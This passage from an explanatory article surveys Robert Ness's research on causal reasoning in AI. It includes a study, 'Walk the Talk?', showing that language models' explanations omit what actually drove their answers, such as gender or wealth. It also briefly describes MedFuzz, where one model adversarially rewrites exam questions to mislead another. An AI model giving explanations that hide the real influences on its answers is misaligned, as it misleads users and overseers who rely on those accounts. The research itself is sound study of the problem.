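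Ness applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such programs usually combine all the information they have about their surroundings into one description of the current state, without separating causes from effects. Ness thinks this is usually good enough, and that collecting more data is often easier than building a causal model. When the host, Alex Molak, concluded that reward is not enough, Ness replied that it "probably is enough for a lot of things".

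Ness thinks the case for causal models is strongest when a program has to act in circumstances missing from its training data and the best action differs from the one it has learned. Causal models can also reduce the amount of data a program needs. He thinks prediction and causal reasoning often pick the same action, but admitted that he had no measure of how often. He wants researchers to give engineers clear guidance on when a standard algorithm will fail, with examples from practical fields such as robotics. That requires detailed knowledge of the field, which researchers have little incentive to acquire when they can publish toy examples.

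The role-playing game is a toy example too, and Ness says he kept it simple so readers could understand it. When the host of the Super Data Science Podcast asked for a real project where causal analysis had made the difference, Ness said all the practical examples he could think of from Microsoft involved products and were confidential.

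## Research on AI models at Microsoft

Ness's product work at Microsoft is confidential, but he also publishes research there. In 2023, Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan published an early example, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. It examines whether language models, which learn from text to predict and generate text, can reason about causes. A journal version followed in 2024.

### Causes learned from text

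The team mostly tested OpenAI's GPT-4. (The transcript of Ness's 2025 interview has GPT-4o, which came out only in 2024.) In one set of tests, the team gave the model the names of two variables, A and B, and asked whether A causes B or B causes A. Ness said on the Super Data Science Podcast that this worked "pretty well" without any data. A statistical algorithm would look for signs of causal direction in a table of measurements, but the language model had only the names and relied on associations between words in its training text. Given "altitude" and "temperature", for example, it could draw on many sentences about cold mountain tops.

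Ness therefore described the model as a kind of causal knowledge base, which can combine findings from many papers about, for instance, a protein and a disease. In the last chapter of *Causal AI*, he uses a model in this way to propose a causal graph, write the DoWhy code for the analysis and fix the bugs. A model could also supply the prior knowledge that Ness's method for choosing cell experiments depended on. It is less useful for the questions biologists most need answered, because nobody has written down the answers yet.

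Critics object that models only repeat causal statements they have read. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving four models questions built from texts published after 1 January 2024, later than the models' training data. All four did much worse than on older question sets, which they may have seen in training. Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the harder version, and Llama 2 got about half the answers right.

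The newness of the questions may not explain the whole drop, because the harder version also contained misleading causal relationships. Chi and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that models predict each word from the words before it, while a sentence can name an effect before its cause. This argument is weak, because a model that processes "the school closed because it rained" from left to right can still learn what "because" means.

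A better way to rule out recall is to put the causal facts in the question and vary them. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) tested four models this way in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* and compared them with 48 people from an earlier experiment. Each question described two causes of one effect. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion both raise social mobility; other versions reverse some of these directions. If mobility is high, learning that urbanisation is also high makes low interest in religion less likely, because urbanisation already explains the mobility. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus made this adjustment more strongly than people, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro adjusted in the wrong direction.

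The better models could reason from causal facts in the prompt, but their answers varied more with the topic than people's did, which suggests that they also drew on background knowledge. The questions were all on the first level of the causal hierarchy, because they asked what one observation implies about another and never what an intervention would do.

Assessments of language models are less favourable on harder questions. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) states that the models still struggle with causal reasoning, even when a question spells out every mechanism. It cites earlier studies for this claim, which may already be out of date because none of the tests described here covers the strongest models of late 2026.

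### Where the assumptions come from

In an episode of the Causal Bandits Podcast recorded in November 2023, Ness gave a theoretical reason for caution. He started from a theorem about the causal hierarchy, under which answering a question on one level requires assumptions from that level, such as a causal graph for interventions or a structural causal model for counterfactuals.

Language models answer counterfactual questions. Ness reasoned that if the answers are reliable, the necessary assumptions must be in the training data, the model's architecture, its learned parameters, or the prompt. He ruled out the training data based on what developers have disclosed about their training methods. Nobody can check which causal assumptions the architecture or learned parameters contain. That leaves the prompt, where users can at least read the assumptions.

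Ness dismissed the training data too quickly. The theorem is about records of how variables behaved, like the town's health records in the vaccine example. Training text also contains what people believe about those variables. For example, a textbook might include the assumption that a vaccine never causes the disease, which no health record could establish. Accident reports, court judgments and novels also contain many claims about what would have happened had events gone differently. Ness made a similar point in 2025, when he said that natural language carries a causal signal because people reason about causes when they talk.

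Training text could therefore supply counterfactual assumptions, but it also supplies false and conflicting ones. A user cannot tell which of them shaped an answer, so the practical half of Ness's argument still holds.

Ness gave an example of the problem on the Super Data Science Podcast. He had asked a model whether people who saw a Netflix promotion for a show and watched the show would have watched it anyway. The model translated the question into mathematics correctly, but its method for estimating the answer from data was subtly wrong because it was valid only under strong assumptions that the model did not mention.

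Ness did not say which assumptions were missing, but monotonicity is a common one for this kind of question. Here it would mean that the promotion never discourages anyone from watching the show. Without this assumption, even a perfect randomised trial would give only a range of answers, as in the vaccine example.

Researchers can also create training data for this purpose. Astorga and colleagues had language models write structural causal models as small Python programs, adding one variable at a time. Running such a program gives the exact answer to any counterfactual question about it, which real-world data never provides. Many of the variables have meaningless four-letter names, so a model cannot rely on recall. Training on these answers improved causal reasoning on unseen medical material and on other researchers' tests. The trained models also outperformed larger models from the same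 family without this training.

However, each question in this training includes the causal model, so the prompt supplies the assumptions, as Ness would recommend. The training teaches a language model how to calculate from those assumptions, but not which assumptions hold for a real drug.

In 2023, Ness was trying to build causal structure into the architecture of AI models. His toy example used three-act film scripts, in which the first act affects the second and both affect the third. A model with this structure could generate third acts for situations missing from its training data. He said he was working on a more practical version.

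### Whether explanations match answers

A model may not use an assumption stated in its prompt. Asking it to explain its answer may not reveal whether it did, because the explanation can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues developed a way to measure how faithfully a model's explanations reflect what influenced its answers.

In their first example, they asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

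Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's explanation names what in fact influenced its answer. The study compares two numbers for each concept in a question, such as age or gender. One is how much the answers shift when the concept changes, and the other is how often the explanations present it as an influence. The measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the answers stay the same and grows as they move apart. The raw percentages for gender in the nursing example give

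0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42

while the mention rate is zero. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the shifts and the mention rates across all its concepts. It is high if the explanations mostly mention the concepts that mattered, and negative if they mostly mention the ones that did not.

To apply this to many questions, the team had GPT-4o list the concepts in each one and rewrite it with a single concept changed or removed. The model under test then answered every version 50 times. Fifty answers give a noisy estimate of each effect, so the team used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together and assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size. If gender strongly affects the answers to several questions, the estimate for another question moves towards a strong effect. The direction can still differ,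 so gender may help a candidate in one question and hurt a candidate in another.

The team tested three models on 30 questions from each of two sets, BBQ and MedQA. BBQ uses ambiguous questions about pairs of people to test for social bias. MedQA's questions come from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
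| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, the low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the model is asked who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell because the situation was ambiguous. When the team removed the information about wealth, the model frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had made it cautious, but GPT-4o did not mention this in its explanations.

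Wealth had an effect of 0.64, but no explanation mentioned it. The men's tasks and the event they had signed up for each had an effect of 0.03. Every explanation mentioned the tasks, and none mentioned the event. The plain correlation between effect and mention rate across the three concepts is −0.50. The hierarchical model raises this to −0.34 because GPT-4o's explanations were more faithful on other questions.

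Matton and colleagues attribute the hidden caution to safety training, which is plausible, although they could not inspect how OpenAI trained the model. GPT-3.5 had a much better score of 0.72 on this question, but what its explanations left out was arguably worse. It was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent if he was rich, yet its explanations never mentioned wealth. A high score therefore does not mean that a model's explanations are reliable.

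The explanations had similar gaps on the medical questions. One question was about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and then refused food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, each of which had less than a third as much effect.

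The method relies partly on GPT-4o, which sometimes made mistakes. It can also miss the effect of a fact that other facts imply. For example, removing a patient's age changes little if the question still includes the fact that the patient is retired. And because the method uses a correlation, which ignores scale, explanations that rarely mention any facts can score well if they mention the important ones slightly more often.

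### Learning the rules of a game

Ness has also applied counterfactuals to world models, which simulate how an environment changes in response to actions. Some developers who have trained such models on video games say the models have learned the rules because the generated play looks right. In *Multiverse Mechanica*, Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026) object that developers cannot tell from this in advance whether a model can learn a given rule. They propose a definition of learning a rule and a game for testing it.

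The game is a simple two-dimensional fantasy battle. In one of its rules, a warrior with a light weapon may carry a shield, a warrior with a heavy weapon may not, and a successful block prevents damage. The team writes such rules as counterfactual statements, for example

P(no damage if the block succeeds, and damage if it fails | shield) ≥ ε

where ε is some number above zero. In other words, in at least a share ε of the episodes with a shield, the block alone decides whether the warrior gets hurt. Under the definition, a model has learned the rule if it satisfies such statements or reproduces the probabilities themselves. Satisfying them is a low bar if ε is small.

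Nobody can observe both halves of this statement in real life, because a block either succeeds or fails. But a game can run the same episode twice. The two runs share starting conditions and a random seed, the number from which a program generates its chance events, but differ in one intervention. Ness had used the same method with simulated cells in 2019.

The team trained OpenJourney-v4, an existing image generator, on such pairs. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description. The starting noise serves as the seed, since it determines everything the description leaves open. For each pair of images, the training ran this process backwards to recover the two starting noises and penalised any difference between them. It also penalised differences in the early steps, where the overall layout takes shape.

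To make a counterfactual image, the model recovers the noise from a real image, changes the description, and generates a new image from that noise. The calculation for the sick resident used the same three steps, with the hidden number in place of the noise.

The team compared the results with the images the game itself produced under the same intervention. The similarity scores in this table are SSIM values, a standard measure that equals 1 for identical images.

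| Training | Seed mismatch | Similarity to true counterfactual | Similarity of reconstruction to input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.793 | 0.358 | 0.776 |
| Layout penalty only | 0.795 | 0.355 | 0.769 |
| Noise penalty only | 0.087 | 0.129 | 0.275 |
| Both penalties | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.429 |

The full training cut the seed mismatch by 88%, but this is weak evidence that the model learned the rules, because the training directly penalised that mismatch. Ordinary training produced images closer to the true counterfactuals. Ness and colleagues describe this as a loss of pixel-level detail. Another possibility is that the model made the two noises agree by discarding information about the scene, which would explain why it also became worse at reconstructing its own input. In the paper's example pictures, the scene stays intact when a shield appears, but these few examples are weaker evidence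 than the averages.

The experiment also used only single frames, taken at the moment an attack lands, and an image generator instead of a world model that produces video. Researchers do not yet have an established way to measure causal consistency across a whole clip. The definition and the game are useful to other researchers, but the training method has not yet shown an advantage. Ness said on the Super Data Science Podcast that he hoped models with explicit rules could combine two games into a new one.

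### Other projects

In *MedFuzz* (2024), one language model rewrites medical exam questions to make another model answer them wrongly. The attacks showed that a model used in a clinic could reflect misconceptions and stereotypes that might harm patients. Ness works on statistical tests of whether such an attack succeeded only by chance.

*From Local to Global* (2024) introduced GraphRAG, a system for answering questions about a whole collection of documents. GraphRAG builds a graph of the people, places and other things in the documents and summarises groups of related ones. Its answers were more comprehensive and varied than those of a standard search for relevant passages. The graph is not causal, since its links can be relations of any kind. Ness contributed experimental design, according to his Microsoft Research profile.

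Ness also studied generative AI in politics with Madeleine Daepp, a Microsoft colleague. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, not deceive them, and often made their use of AI obvious. The researchers therefore worry less about realistic fakes than about how cheaply AI can spread messages across languages and evade detection.

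### Alignment and control

On the Causal Bandits Podcast, Ness contrasted alignment with objective truth. A vaccine study should be right about the vaccine, but a model of human reasoning should match how people think, even where they are mistaken. For example, people are more likely to imagine how things could have gone differently when they hear "I broke the machine" than when they hear "I failed to maintain the machine". Ness suggested building such habits into a model, then removing the biases before anyone uses it. He called this an interesting path towards artificial general intelligence, which he thinks would need to reason about cause and effect.

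In December 2024, Ness defined alignment in the more common way, as making sure that models fit human values and goals. This can conflict with alignment in the sense of copying people, because a model that copies their mistakes may serve their goals badly. On the podcast *Ideas*, with Badanes and Daepp, Ness said that much alignment research treated fitting human values as a technical problem, whereas statisticians learn to ask the people concerned what they want. In Taiwan, people worried that models would reflect Chinese values, because far more of the Mandarin text online comes from China. In India, a YouTuber had tried to find out whether GPT-4 was for or against one of the country's founding figures. Ness concluded that alignment problems are "local and contextual".

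Ness's idea of control includes using ordinary statistics to make language models reliable in real applications and giving users "knobs" to adjust a model's output. If someone asks an image generator for the same picture with red glasses instead of blue, only the glasses and whatever depends on them should change. Ness pointed out that this is a counterfactual question, and complained in 2023 that image generators often changed the background as well.
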